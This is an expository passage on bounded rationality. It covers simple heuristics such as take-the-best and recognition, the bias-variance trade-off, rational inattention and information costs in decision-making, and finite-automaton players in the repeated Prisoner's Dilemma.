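The Everest chain does well after ten steps because every region of plausible answers is easy to reach from the start. Suppose instead that two explanations are equally probable, and the only path between them runs through a third that is a thousand times less probable. A chain that starts at one explanation and proposes moves to either side with equal probability will take about 4,000 steps on average to reach the other. After 100 steps, it still has about a 98% chance of being where it started. Someone who reasons this way will be almost certain of an explanation whose probability is about ½.

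The formula for anchoring still holds in this case, but r is 0.9995 instead of 0.8. The chain's answers don't reveal the difference, and repeating the inference from the same starting point gives the same answer. Running several chains from very different guesses is a better test, because if they disagree, at least one has not run for long enough. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the chains may have missed the same possibility.

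Whether a simple distribution fits well enough depends on the decision. Suppose two quantities have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a standard deviation of 1, and an agent uses variational inference to approximate them with independent normal curves. The approximation gets both averages right but gives standard deviations of only 0.44. This doesn't matter if the agent needs only the averages, but an engineer who uses the approximation to set a safety margin will make the margin less than half as wide as it should be.

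## When does a simple rule beat a full calculation?

A person who reasons from a few samples tries to approximate a Bayesian answer, and is usually less accurate the further their answer is from it. Other simple rules don't approximate a larger calculation, yet they sometimes predict better than methods that use far more information. Gigerenzer, Todd and their colleagues call a rule ecologically rational when it suits the structure of the environment where people use it, an idea that comes from Simon's scissors. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, judge rules by their accuracy, speed and economy in real environments rather than by whether they obey the axioms of probability or expected utility.

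A rule can therefore be good in one situation and bad in another. A baseball player can catch a ball that is already high in the air by watching it and running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The player reaches the landing point without estimating wind, spin or distance. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) point out in *Homo Heuristicus* that the rule fails if the batter has only just hit the ball.

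### Take-the-best, tallying and recognition

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two objects scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, which are yes-or-no facts related to the answer. The validity of a cue is

v = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of pairs in which the cue pointed to the right city and W the number in which it pointed to the wrong one. Pairs in which both cities have the same value don't count. The rule has four steps:

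1. Look up the cue with the highest validity.
2. If only one city has the feature, stop and choose that city.
3. If both have it or neither does, go to the next most valid cue.
4. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

Here is an invented example.

| Cue | Validity | Aston | Borley |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.0 | No | No |
| Top-division football team | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| University | 0.8 | No | Yes |
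| Airport | 0.8 | No | Yes |

The first cue does not distinguish between the cities, but the second favours Aston, so take-the-best chooses Aston without using the university or airport cues. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city, giving them equal weight, and chooses Borley by two to one.

The better choice depends on how the cues are related. Suppose the two cities are equally likely to be larger before any cues are considered, and the cues err independently. The football team gives odds of 9 to 1 for Aston, while the university and the airport each give 4 to 1 for Borley, or 16 to 1 together. The combined odds are 16 to 9 for Borley, or 64%. But if every city with a university also has an airport, and vice versa, the airport adds no information. The odds are then 9 to 4 for Aston, or 69%, so stopping early, as take-the-best does, gives the better choice.

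Take-the-best also makes the same choices as a weighted sum of all the cues if each weight is larger than all the later weights combined. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, no combination of later cues can outweigh an earlier one.

The recognition heuristic needs even less information. When judging which of two cities is larger, a person who has heard of only one chooses that one. This works when people hear more often about large cities than small ones, and it can make partial ignorance useful. Suppose the recognised city is larger in 80% of the pairs where a person recognises only one, and the person is right 60% of the time when they recognise both. Someone who recognises all 100 cities on a list scores 60%, while someone who recognises 50 of them scores about 68%, even though they have to guess when they recognise neither. This assumes that the 80% stays the same however many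 cities a person knows, and the advantage disappears if their other knowledge is as reliable as recognition.

### Twenty data sets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared simple rules with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting several cues at once. Regression chooses the weights that best fit the known data and allows for correlations between the cues. The 20 data sets covered subjects such as house prices, school dropout rates and how long mammals sleep. Each method learned from part of a data set, and the researchers then measured how well it fitted those cases and how well it predicted the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer give these averages:

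| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known data best but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost only four. Regression had overfitted, meaning it had picked up accidental features of the known cases. Take-the-best predicted the new data best, although it used less than a third of the cues.

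The margins are small. The researchers had also turned quantities such as floor area into yes-or-no cues by splitting them at the median. All the methods received these same cues, but regression can normally use the full quantities.

Take-the-best has also been tested against stronger methods than regression. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared it with a neural network and several other learning methods on the city problem. Take-the-best matched or beat them when all the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Henry Brighton later noticed that the tests included the cities used for training, which favoured methods that overfit. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best beat the other methods at every sample size, and he found the same result in most of the 20 data sets.

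More data can still reverse the ranking. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house prices and found that take-the-best predicted better after 20 training comparisons, while regression predicted better after 100. They drew the training and test pairs from the same 22 houses, so most houses in the test pairs had already appeared in training. This may have helped regression more than a test on unfamiliar houses would.

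### Why ignoring data can help

The usual explanation divides a method's average squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation that no method can predict.

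Suppose a baker opens a stall where demand averages 54 loaves a day, with a standard deviation of 10. One rule is to always expect 50. Its bias is −4, so it has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. Another rule is to expect the average of the past n days, which has no bias but a variance of 100/n. Leaving out the daily noise of 100 that both rules share, the expected squared error after four days is 16 for the fixed rule and 25 for the average. After 25 days, the average's error is only 4. The fixed rule is more accurate until the baker has seven days of data.

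Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that take-the-best also succeeds by keeping variance low. They compared it with a "greedy" version that ranks each cue by its validity among the pairs that earlier cues leave undecided. The greedy ranking fits known data better, but it estimates each later validity from fewer pairs. In the city problem, this ranking lowered the accuracy of take-the-best to roughly that of its more complex rivals. In two artificial environments where ordinary take-the-best had no bias, it beat the greedy version in one and lost in the other, almost entirely because of variance. So a rule that matches the structure of an environment can still learn from it less efficiently than a rival.

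The baker's formula does not apply directly to choices between cities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Such choices are either right or wrong, and bias and variance do not simply add up for such errors. A wildly inaccurate estimate of the difference in population does no harm if it still leads to the right choice. The formula shows why estimating many quantities from few cases is risky, but it does not predict how many pairs a rule will get wrong.

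We might expect the same effect in investment, because returns are noisy. One study tested 14 optimising methods, which estimated their parameters from ten years of data, against dividing money equally among the available funds. Across seven investment problems, none of the 14 consistently earned better returns than the equal split.

### Is less information ever better?

Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded that when a simple rule wins in this way, a mind would gain nothing from a complex strategy even if thinking were free. Parpart and colleagues disagree. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w to minimise

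squared prediction error + θ · Σ wᵢ²

The penalty θ corresponds to the strength of a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. Suppose the direction of each cue is also known in advance. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the relative weights affect a comparison between two cities, so the model reduces to counting cues, which is tallying. A different prior, which suppresses the model's estimates of correlations between cues, leads to take-the-best when combined with that rule's way of choosing.

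The heuristics are therefore extreme cases of Bayesian models, with regression at the other end of the scale. Parpart and colleagues tested priors of different strengths on the same 20 data sets, and a prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every one. They argue that heuristics do well because they have a strong prior that is roughly right, and that a model that also learns from the remaining information can do better.

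The baker can make a similar compromise by mixing the two rules, with an estimate that moves a fraction of the way from 50 toward the observed average. If stalls typically differ from 50 by about 4 loaves, the best fraction after four days is 0.39. The next table shows the baker's error without the noise.

| Rule | After 4 days | After 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always expect 50 | 16 | 16 |
| Average of past days | 25 | 4 |
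| Mixture, if stalls typically differ by 4 | 9.8 | 3.2 |
| Mixture, if the baker wrongly assumes 20 | 22.2 | 3.9 |

The well-chosen mixture beats both simple rules at both times. But a baker who wrongly assumes that stalls differ by about 20 loaves trusts the first few days too much, and does worse than one who ignores them. Parpart and colleagues' result refutes the claim that throwing information away is best in principle, but it doesn't show that a person with little experience can find a prior good enough to beat the heuristic.

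Their tests also changed the explanation for tallying's success. When they gave every model the direction of each cue, ordinary regression beat tallying. The heuristics beat regression only when the methods had to learn the directions from the data. Some of regression's poor performance therefore came from getting a cue's direction wrong, not from trying to weight cues unequally.

### The dispute with Kahneman and Tversky

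Kahneman and Tversky judged people's heuristics against the rules of probability. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's taxis are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was Blue. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it was Blue is (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or 41%. The most common answer was 80%, as if the proportions of taxis didn't matter.

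Gigerenzer objected that people need to make good inferences about the world, which is a different goal from obeying the rules of probability. He and others showed that some of the errors depend on how experimenters present the problem. When experimenters asked how many women like Linda are bank tellers, instead of how probable it is that she is one, the share of people who made the error fell from 77% to 27%. In another problem, people judged from a description whether someone was a lawyer or an engineer. They stopped neglecting the proportions of the two professions when they drew the descriptions blindly from an urn themselves.

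He also complained that labels such as "representativeness" (judging by similarity) explain too much. Researchers used representativeness to explain both why gamblers expect a long run of red to end and why basketball fans expect a scoring run to continue. Unless a theory specifies what people compare with what, it can explain either belief. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that experimenters can measure representativeness directly, so it needs no definition in advance. They considered the wider dispute largely a matter of terminology.

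The two sides disagree about more than terminology, because they use different standards, accuracy and coherence. Accuracy is appealing for judgments of city sizes, where we can look up the answer, but it can mislead. If fewer than 3% of card payments are fraudulent, a rule that calls every payment legitimate is right more than 97% of the time but catches no fraud. Coherence is useful when nobody knows the answer yet. If someone gives two mutually exclusive events probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, we know that at least one probability is wrong before either event can happen. Take-the-best also requires some coherence, since a person who ranked three cues in a circle would not know which to check first.

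Changing how a problem is presented does not eliminate the errors either. More than a quarter of people still made the Linda error when asked about frequencies, and many real decisions come with a stated probability and no set of cases to draw from.

### Do people use these rules?

The evidence is strongest for the recognition heuristic. Todd and Gigerenzer report experiments in which over 90% of participants chose in line with it when comparing cities, even after learning facts about the recognised cities that should have changed their choices. In a related result, portfolios of widely recognised companies matched and often beat those of professional investors over a short period. Todd and Gigerenzer are more cautious here, concluding that recognition could work as an investment rule but not that investors use it.

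Most of the evidence for take-the-best comes from computer simulations of how well it performs. People's choices alone are a weak test of whether they use it, because different rules often lead to the same choice. Parpart and colleagues suggest that people may use an intermediate strategy that weights all the cues, whose choices a heuristic happens to match. Chater and colleagues pointed out that stopping after one cue saves little time if the mind examines cues in parallel rather than one after another.

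Gigerenzer and Brighton report that when a problem is new, a substantial proportion of people wait until two cues point to the same option instead of stopping at one. This makes sense if they don't yet know which cues are valid, and it fits the evidence that people learn to match strategies to problems.

### How do the rules come to fit?

The average of 2.4 cues doesn't include the work of ranking the cues by validity, which a person has to do before using take-the-best. With 100 cities there are 4,950 pairs, and calculating the exact validity of one cue requires taking all of them into account. Defenders reply that learning a usable order takes less effort than critics suppose. The minimalist rule gives them some support, since it scored 65% on new data without ranking the cues, although using it still requires knowing which way each cue points.

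The larger theory is that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of many heuristics, each fitted to different environments by evolution, development or learning. Ten cues can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so there are about 6 × 10³² ways to choose one order for each of five kinds of situation. That number alone proves little, because a clever search need not try every combination. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) makes the stronger argument that adaptation is itself intractable. In the toolbox theory, each heuristic is easy to use, but whatever process produced the toolbox must do the hard computation. According to *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, a process that guaranteed even minimal rationality would need astronomical resources.

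This is awkward for the theory's supporters because they had used intractability as an argument against their rivals. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, when they proposed take-the-best, argued that Bayesian calculations become intractable for ordinary human minds when there are many redundant cues. Van Rooij, who co-wrote the "demons" argument, said in *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017) that supporters of heuristics had lost their advantage, but that it was still an open question which theory of rationality was best.

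A defender of the theory can answer that evolution does not guarantee good rules. Many species die out, and the survivors may be those whose environments happened to make good rules easy to find. This is a reasonable reply to a worst-case result, but the theory must still state what makes the actual problems easy, as van Rooij asked of Bayesian models of the mind. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) extends the intractability objection to the main alternatives, resource rationality and the view that the mind consists of many specialised modules.

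Some researchers have begun to model adaptation directly. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational account of how people discover different heuristics. The account relies on meta-learning, in which a system uses experience with many tasks to improve how it learns a new one. Such a model can show that a limited learner finds good rules in particular environments, even if no learner could do so in all of them.

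## What follows if information has a price?

Someone who uses take-the-best saves effort by ignoring most cues. Another model of limited agents lets them use any information they like but charges them for each unit. The units come from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication.

### Three measures of information

The entropy of a probability distribution p measures how uncertain it is:

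H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.50, and a two-headed coin has none.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p has moved from a starting distribution p₀:

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) log( p(x)/p₀(x) )

The divergence between two distributions is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Moving from a probability of 50% to 80% gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, and moving from 50% to certainty gives 0.69. Variational inference uses the same measure to find the best simple approximation to a complicated distribution.

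The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which observing one reduces the entropy of the other. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely and a forecast is right 80% of the time in either case. The forecast reduces the entropy of the weather from 0.69 nats to 0.50, so it carries 0.19 nats of information about the weather. This is also the average KL divergence between a person's beliefs before and after hearing the forecast.

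### Paying to depart from a default

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) base the price of information on physics. Suppose a single molecule moves freely in a box at a constant temperature. Pushing it into one half of the box with a piston settles one yes-or-no question about where it is and takes a certain amount of work. Pushing it into a quarter settles two questions and takes twice as much work. Every real agent is a physical system, so changing its state also takes some work.

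They then derive the cost of information from three assumptions. The cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of those that remain, it rises as that probability falls, and narrowing in two steps costs the same in total as narrowing in one. Only a cost proportional to −log(probability) satisfies all three assumptions.

An agent starts with a default policy p₀, the probabilities with which it would choose each action without deliberating. Deliberation changes these to p, and the agent picks p to maximise

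Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀)

The first term is expected utility, and 1/β is the price of each nat of departure from the default. The solution is

p*(a) = p₀(a) e^(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(b) e^(βU(b))

To check this, substitute p* into the definition of the divergence. For any policy p, the quantity to be maximised turns out to equal

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) D(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive. The agent therefore does best when p = p*, which gives a net value of (1/β) log Z. If the default is uniform, p* is the softmax choice rule. The agent then accepts some mistakes because the information penalty for making them rarer would exceed the gain.

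Suppose that two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the default is uniform.

| β | Chance of the better action | Divergence (nats) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.69 | 0.93 |

With β = 0 the agent follows its default, and as β grows it approaches the perfect maximiser. For values in between, the default strongly affects what the agent does. An agent that takes the better action 10% of the time by default takes it only 23% of the time at β = 1.

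β is an exchange rate between utility and information, not the amount of computation an agent has. Doubling every utility changes the agent's choices exactly as doubling β does, so an observer cannot tell from those choices whether the agent cares more about the outcome or finds it easier to deliberate.

Ortega and Braun also apply the formula to beliefs. A negative β describes a pessimist, who gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. With β = −1, the pessimist values an even chance of 1 or 0 at about 0.38, while a risk-neutral person values it at 0.5.

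Physicists call an expression like this, which combines energy with entropy, a free energy. The term is easily confused with the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston's quantity measures how badly an organism's model of the world accounts for what it senses, and it is an upper bound on how surprising those sensations are. The organism can lower it by revising its beliefs or by acting so that its sensations match its expectations. In Ortega and Braun's model, an agent has a utility function and incurs a penalty for departing from habit, so a hungry animal looks for food because food has high utility. Friston's model has no separate utility function, and the animal looks for food because it expects to be well fed, which makes hunger surprising.

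Ortega and Braun's formula becomes Bayes' theorem if p₀ is a prior belief, β is 1 and the utility of a hypothesis is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the evidence. This overlap with Friston's mathematics concerns updating beliefs, and does not support his broader claim that all behaviour reduces surprise.

### When the default is chosen too

Ortega and Braun take the agent's default as given, but in rational inattention, a theory from economics, the default follows from the agent's other choices. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) proposed that people's actions depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that can carry only so many bits per second. A shopkeeper with such a limit would be slow to change prices because she could not follow every change in her costs. In *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics*,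 Sims (2010) hoped the theory would explain many of the delays seen in whole economies. Later models usually replace the fixed limit with a price, λ, for each unit of mutual information.

The agent knows the probability μ(s) of each state of the world and can study the state in any way it likes before acting. It never pays to distinguish between two signals that lead to the same action, so the agent buys only the information that its actions reveal. If P(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and P(a) is the average of this over all states, the agent pays

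λ Σ μ(s) D( P(·|s) ‖ P(·) )

This is Ortega and Braun's cost, averaged over the states, with λ in place of 1/β and the agent's average behaviour P as the default. This default minimises the average divergence, since any other default q increases it by D(P‖q).

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, showed that the best strategy follows a modified logit rule:

P(a|s) = P(a) e^(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ P(b) e^(u(b,s)/λ)

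If all the options look alike beforehand, P(a) is the same for each and the rule is ordinary softmax. Economists had long used softmax. They usually derived it by assuming that people misjudge each option by a random amount drawn from a particular distribution, although nobody had a good reason for choosing that distribution. Softmax is also the basis of quantal response equilibrium in game theory.

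Letting the agent choose its default removes a well-known flaw in softmax. Suppose a commuter takes the train or the bus with equal probability, and a second company starts running identical buses. Softmax with equal payoffs gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the chance of taking a bus rises to two thirds. A rationally inattentive commuter who knows that the two buses are the same ignores the duplicate and still takes the train half the time.

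### An inspector who may not look

An inspector must judge whether a machine part is sound or faulty. A right answer pays 1, a wrong one pays 0, and 80% of parts are sound, so always answering "sound" earns 0.8 on average. Complete information would raise the average payoff by only 0.2 and would cost 0.50λ, where 0.50 is the entropy of the 80:20 split.

The logit rule implies that if the inspector ever gives both answers, each is right with probability

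e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

At λ = 1 the formula gives 0.73. An inspector who gathered information would then be only 73% sure that a part she judged "sound" was sound, down from 80% before looking, and even less sure about parts given the other verdict. This is impossible, because her beliefs after looking must average out to her belief before. Her best policy is therefore to pass every part without looking. At λ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.88, which exceeds 0.8, so she looks.

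| λ | Sound parts judged correctly | Faulty parts judged correctly | All parts judged correctly | Information (nats) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 47% | 88% | 0.14 | 0.813 |
| 0.25 | over 99% | 93% | 98% | 0.41 | 0.879 |

The inspector gains from looking only when λ is below 1/ln 4, or about 0.72. At λ = 0.5, she still passes more than half of the faulty parts and gains only 0.013 over not looking. With λ still at 0.5, she would stop looking if more than 88% of the parts were sound.

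At λ = 1 the answer "faulty" has an average probability of zero, so the inspector never gives it, even for a part that has broken in two. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out that the theory thus explains why people seriously consider only some of their options. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) extends the theory to agents who also find it costly to identify the options. These agents' choices shift towards the characteristics that are most common around them.

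The logit form depends on using Shannon's measure of information. In the published version of the 2017 article, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show that, for a given prior, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds a random error to the value of each option. Whether choices follow the softmax form therefore does not settle whether people are economising on information.

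### Do people buy information this way?

Testing the general theory means checking whether *any* cost of information could explain someone's behaviour. Caplin and Dean (2014) developed such a test in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* and found that, in simple cases, people adjust their attention to incentives.

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four experiments in which people saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose an action whose payoff depended on how many were red. Participants knew the probabilities beforehand. They had no time limit and could have counted the balls every time, but very few did.

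In the first experiment, 28 people saw either 49 or 51 red balls. Option *a* always gave 50 points towards the chance of a prize. In one version, option *b* gave 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 55 if there were 51, so knowing the number made little difference to the points people could expect. Then a third option, *c*, was added, which gave 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made it worth looking carefully, and anyone who found 51 red balls should pick *b*. Across all versions, adding *c* raised the share of people choosing *b* when there were 51 red balls from 28% to 56%. Randomly varying tastes alone can't explain this, because a new option could then never make an existing one more popular. Matějka and McKay had shown that rational inattention allows it.

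In the second experiment, 52 people judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. The general theory requires only that people use the information they have sensibly and that their accuracy does not fall as the reward rises. These are weak requirements, and 81% of the participants showed no significant violation of either. Average accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. This counts against Sims's original fixed limit, under which people could not gather more information for a larger reward.

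The specific theory, with a constant price per nat, did much worse. An accuracy of 67% for a 5-point reward implies a price of about 7 points per nat. At that price, people should be right more than 99.99% of the time when the reward is 95 points. They were right 75% of the time, which implies a price of about 86 points per nat. Averaging over people with different prices could produce some of this weak response to higher rewards, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the theory predicts and 8 a significantly stronger one.

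Caplin and Dean's earlier paper, *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, also found that people respond too little to incentives. Dean and Neligh's paper incorporated the overlapping parts of that work, so the two results are not independent confirmations.

The third experiment tested the inspector's behaviour. Its 54 participants earned $10 for correctly distinguishing 47 red balls from 53, and the probability of one state rose from 50% to 60%, 75% and 85%. In theory, someone whose choices are right 70% of the time at even odds should stop looking once one state has a probability above 70%. Of the people who should have stopped, about 30% always chose the likelier option, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. This difference is in the predicted direction, but most people who should have stopped looking still chose both options.

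### Some things are harder to tell apart

Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so telling 50 red balls from 51 takes as much information as telling 50 from 90. In the fourth experiment, 23 people judged which half of a range the number of red balls fell in. With 20 possible numbers from 41 to 60, for example, one action paid $10 for the lower ten and the other paid $10 for the upper ten. The payoffs are the same for 51 red balls as for 60, so the theory predicts equally many mistakes for each. People made many more mistakes near the middle, and their accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50.

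Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed a remedy in 2017. They group the states into overlapping "neighbourhoods" and assign a separate cost to information within each. If 50 and 51 share a neighbourhood, the cost is high for an agent that switches completely from one answer to the other between them. The cost is lower if the agent changes its answer gradually over several neighbouring numbers, so it makes mistakes near the boundary.

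Dean and Neligh fitted several cost functions to the combined data from the second and fourth experiments and compared them using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The standard theory scored 1,689. Adding neighbourhoods alone left the score almost unchanged, at 1,690, because it didn't explain people's weak response to incentives. Combining neighbourhoods with a more flexible measure than Shannon's entropy lowered the score to 647. In the published article, Dean and Neligh (2023) still concluded that people ration their attention, but not at a constant price per unit of Shannon information. The better model has three parameters instead of one, and someone has to decide which states are neighbours before using it on a new problem.

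### The shopper who misses a price

A shopper choosing amounts of many goods faces a much larger problem than an inspector choosing between two answers. *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2014) argues that models of noisy signals become too complicated to apply to the shopper's problem. In its model, the agent instead builds a simplified picture of the world, in which most variables keep their usual values, and optimises within it.

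Each variable i differs from its usual value by xᵢ, and the agent pays it some attention mᵢ between 0 and 1. It acts as if the difference were mᵢxᵢ. Suppose the best action equals x and the agent loses half the square of any error. If x has an average of zero and a variance of σ², the agent chooses m to minimise

½(1 − m)²σ² + κm

where κ is the price of attention. The solution is m = 1 − κ/σ² if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. With κ = 1, a variable with a variance of 4 gets an attention of 0.75, and one with a variance of 0.8 gets none at all. When variables differ in how much they affect the best action, that also counts towards their importance. A sparse model in this sense is one with many zeros. A penalty proportional to m² would leave every variable with a little attention, and a fixed fee per variable would make attention jump suddenly as a variable became more important.

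In Gabaix's consumer example, the shopper has a budget of 3 and gets a utility of ln c₁ + ln c₂ from amounts c₁ and c₂ of two goods. The prices are 1 and 2, but the shopper perceives both as 1. A fully attentive shopper would spend half the budget on each good and buy 1.5 and 0.75 units. The inattentive shopper wants equal amounts and plans to buy 1.5 units of each, which would cost 4.5 at the true prices. Gabaix imagines a cashier who tells the shopper the total, after which the shopper cuts back to 1 unit of each good to stay within the budget. An attentive shopper could have reached the same utility with about 2.83, so the mistake wastes about 6% of the budget.

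The model also produces money illusion. If both prices and the budget rise by 10%, nothing real has changed, and an attentive shopper buys the same goods as before. Suppose our shopper fully notices the first price but still assumes the second is 1. The first good now seems relatively more expensive, so the shopper buys about 0.94 units of it and 1.03 of the other.

Gabaix cites field studies that estimate this kind of attention. In one, people reacted to a 10% sales tax as if it were 3.5%, a weight of 0.35. In another, car buyers gave petrol prices a weight of 0.72, although a third study could not rule out full attention to them. These weights matter when economists infer preferences from purchases. If shoppers barely react to a tax, an economist might conclude that they do not mind paying it, when many have not noticed it.

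Partial attention is easier to find in such data than the rule for allocating it. Gabaix acknowledges that no experiment has determined the exact shape of the attention function. The agent also has to know how variable and important each factor is before deciding to ignore it, so Simon's complaint about Stigler's searcher applies here too. Gabaix suggests that fast, unconscious processes select what comes to mind. This may be true, but the model leaves out how they do it and how much work it takes.

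### Do bits measure computation?

A digit of π carries about 3.3 bits of information if all ten digits seem equally likely. This is true of both the third decimal place, which many people know by heart, and the remote digit in Savage's bet, which took €1,000 of machine time to compute. A logically omniscient agent would already know both digits, so the information would cost it nothing. Neither the 3.3 bits nor the zero cost reflects the work of computing the digit.

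The same gap appears in search. Identifying one name among about a million takes 20 bits of information. If the list is in alphabetical order, 20 comparisons are enough, because each one halves the part that remains. If it is in random order, the search takes about half a million checks on average. Liu's hardness results are a more extreme case, since they hold even when there are only two possible signals, which carry at most one bit. Conversely, a computer can copy a billion bits with almost no calculation.

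Bits set a minimum on how many yes-or-no questions an agent must ask if it can learn in no other way. Identifying one of a million equally likely names takes at least about 20 questions on average. Bits are also a natural measure when the limit is a channel, such as a telephone line, a glance at a screen or a memory with limited space. They suit the inspector's problem if anyone who looks closely enough can see the fault, but not if finding it requires a long calculation from the measurements.

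The price could vary with the problem. In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), it can be lower when the information is well organised and easy to interpret. Ortega and Braun likewise allow a different conversion rate for each device, since it takes more work to turn a train around than to turn over a coin. A high enough price per bit could then represent the long calculation behind a digit of π, but setting that price would require knowing how hard the calculation was, which information theory does not measure.

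## What changes in a game when the players are limited?

In a game, each player's best choice depends on what the others do, so a limit on one player can change what all of them should do. By contrast, a shopper who misses a price mainly affects herself. Researchers have studied limits on players' memory, on how many steps they reason through, and on how precisely they choose. A limit on memory can even leave every player better off.

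### A game with a known last round

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect.

When unlimited players know exactly how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. If an equilibrium included cooperation, there would be a last round in which someone cooperated. A player who cooperated in that round could instead defect from then on, gaining a point at once and losing nothing afterwards, because both players were going to defect anyway, so the original strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium. People in experiments do cooperate in such games, so economists have looked for an assumption to drop.

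One assumption to question is that players can use any strategy. A strategy must specify a move after every possible history of the other player's moves. According to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, this gives 2^(2ⁿ − 1) strategies for n rounds. Neyman observes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for 100 rounds, writing down this number would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

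### Too few states to count the rounds

A finite automaton is a simple model of a player with limited memory. It has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. Each state specifies a move, and the automaton's next state depends on its current state and the other player's move. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move, needs two states.

Suppose both players use tit-for-tat for N rounds. They cooperate throughout and get 3N each. A player can do better against tit-for-tat only by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, which gets 3N + 1. Defecting earlier brings retaliation that takes away more than the defection gained. But an automaton needs N states to defect only in the last round. While the other player keeps cooperating, the automaton's next state depends only on its present one, so if it returns to an earlier state,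 it repeats the same loop. It therefore needs N − 1 different cooperating states, followed by one that defects. If each player has at least two states but fewer than N, neither can do this, and tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. Scott Aaronson uses this version of the result in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

Abraham Neyman proved a much stronger result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any whole number k, if the number of rounds N is large enough and both automata have between N^(1/k) and Nᵏ states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the cooperative payoff of 3. The upper limit can be far larger than N, so the players can have more than enough states to count the rounds, and the equilibrium strategies must require them to remember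 something else.

The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* outlines a proof, published by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis in 1994, that uses "business cards". Each player opens with a random series of moves, its card, and the two then play a few rounds to even out their scores. After that, they repeat a cycle in which they cooperate for a while and then play a series of moves that combines both cards. If a player gets this series wrong, the other defects for the rest of the game.

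To see how this uses up memory, suppose that there are 1,000 rounds, a million states and cards of 13 moves. There are 8,192 cards, and the automaton needs separate states for each one, or it would confuse two cards and fail the test. That leaves about 122 states per card. If the cycle uses all of them, the automaton cannot also count to 1,000. It could free enough states to count after one card by giving up the states for roughly seven others. But counting would gain only one point when that card came up, while the automaton would lose about two points a round for the rest of the game if any of the seven came up.

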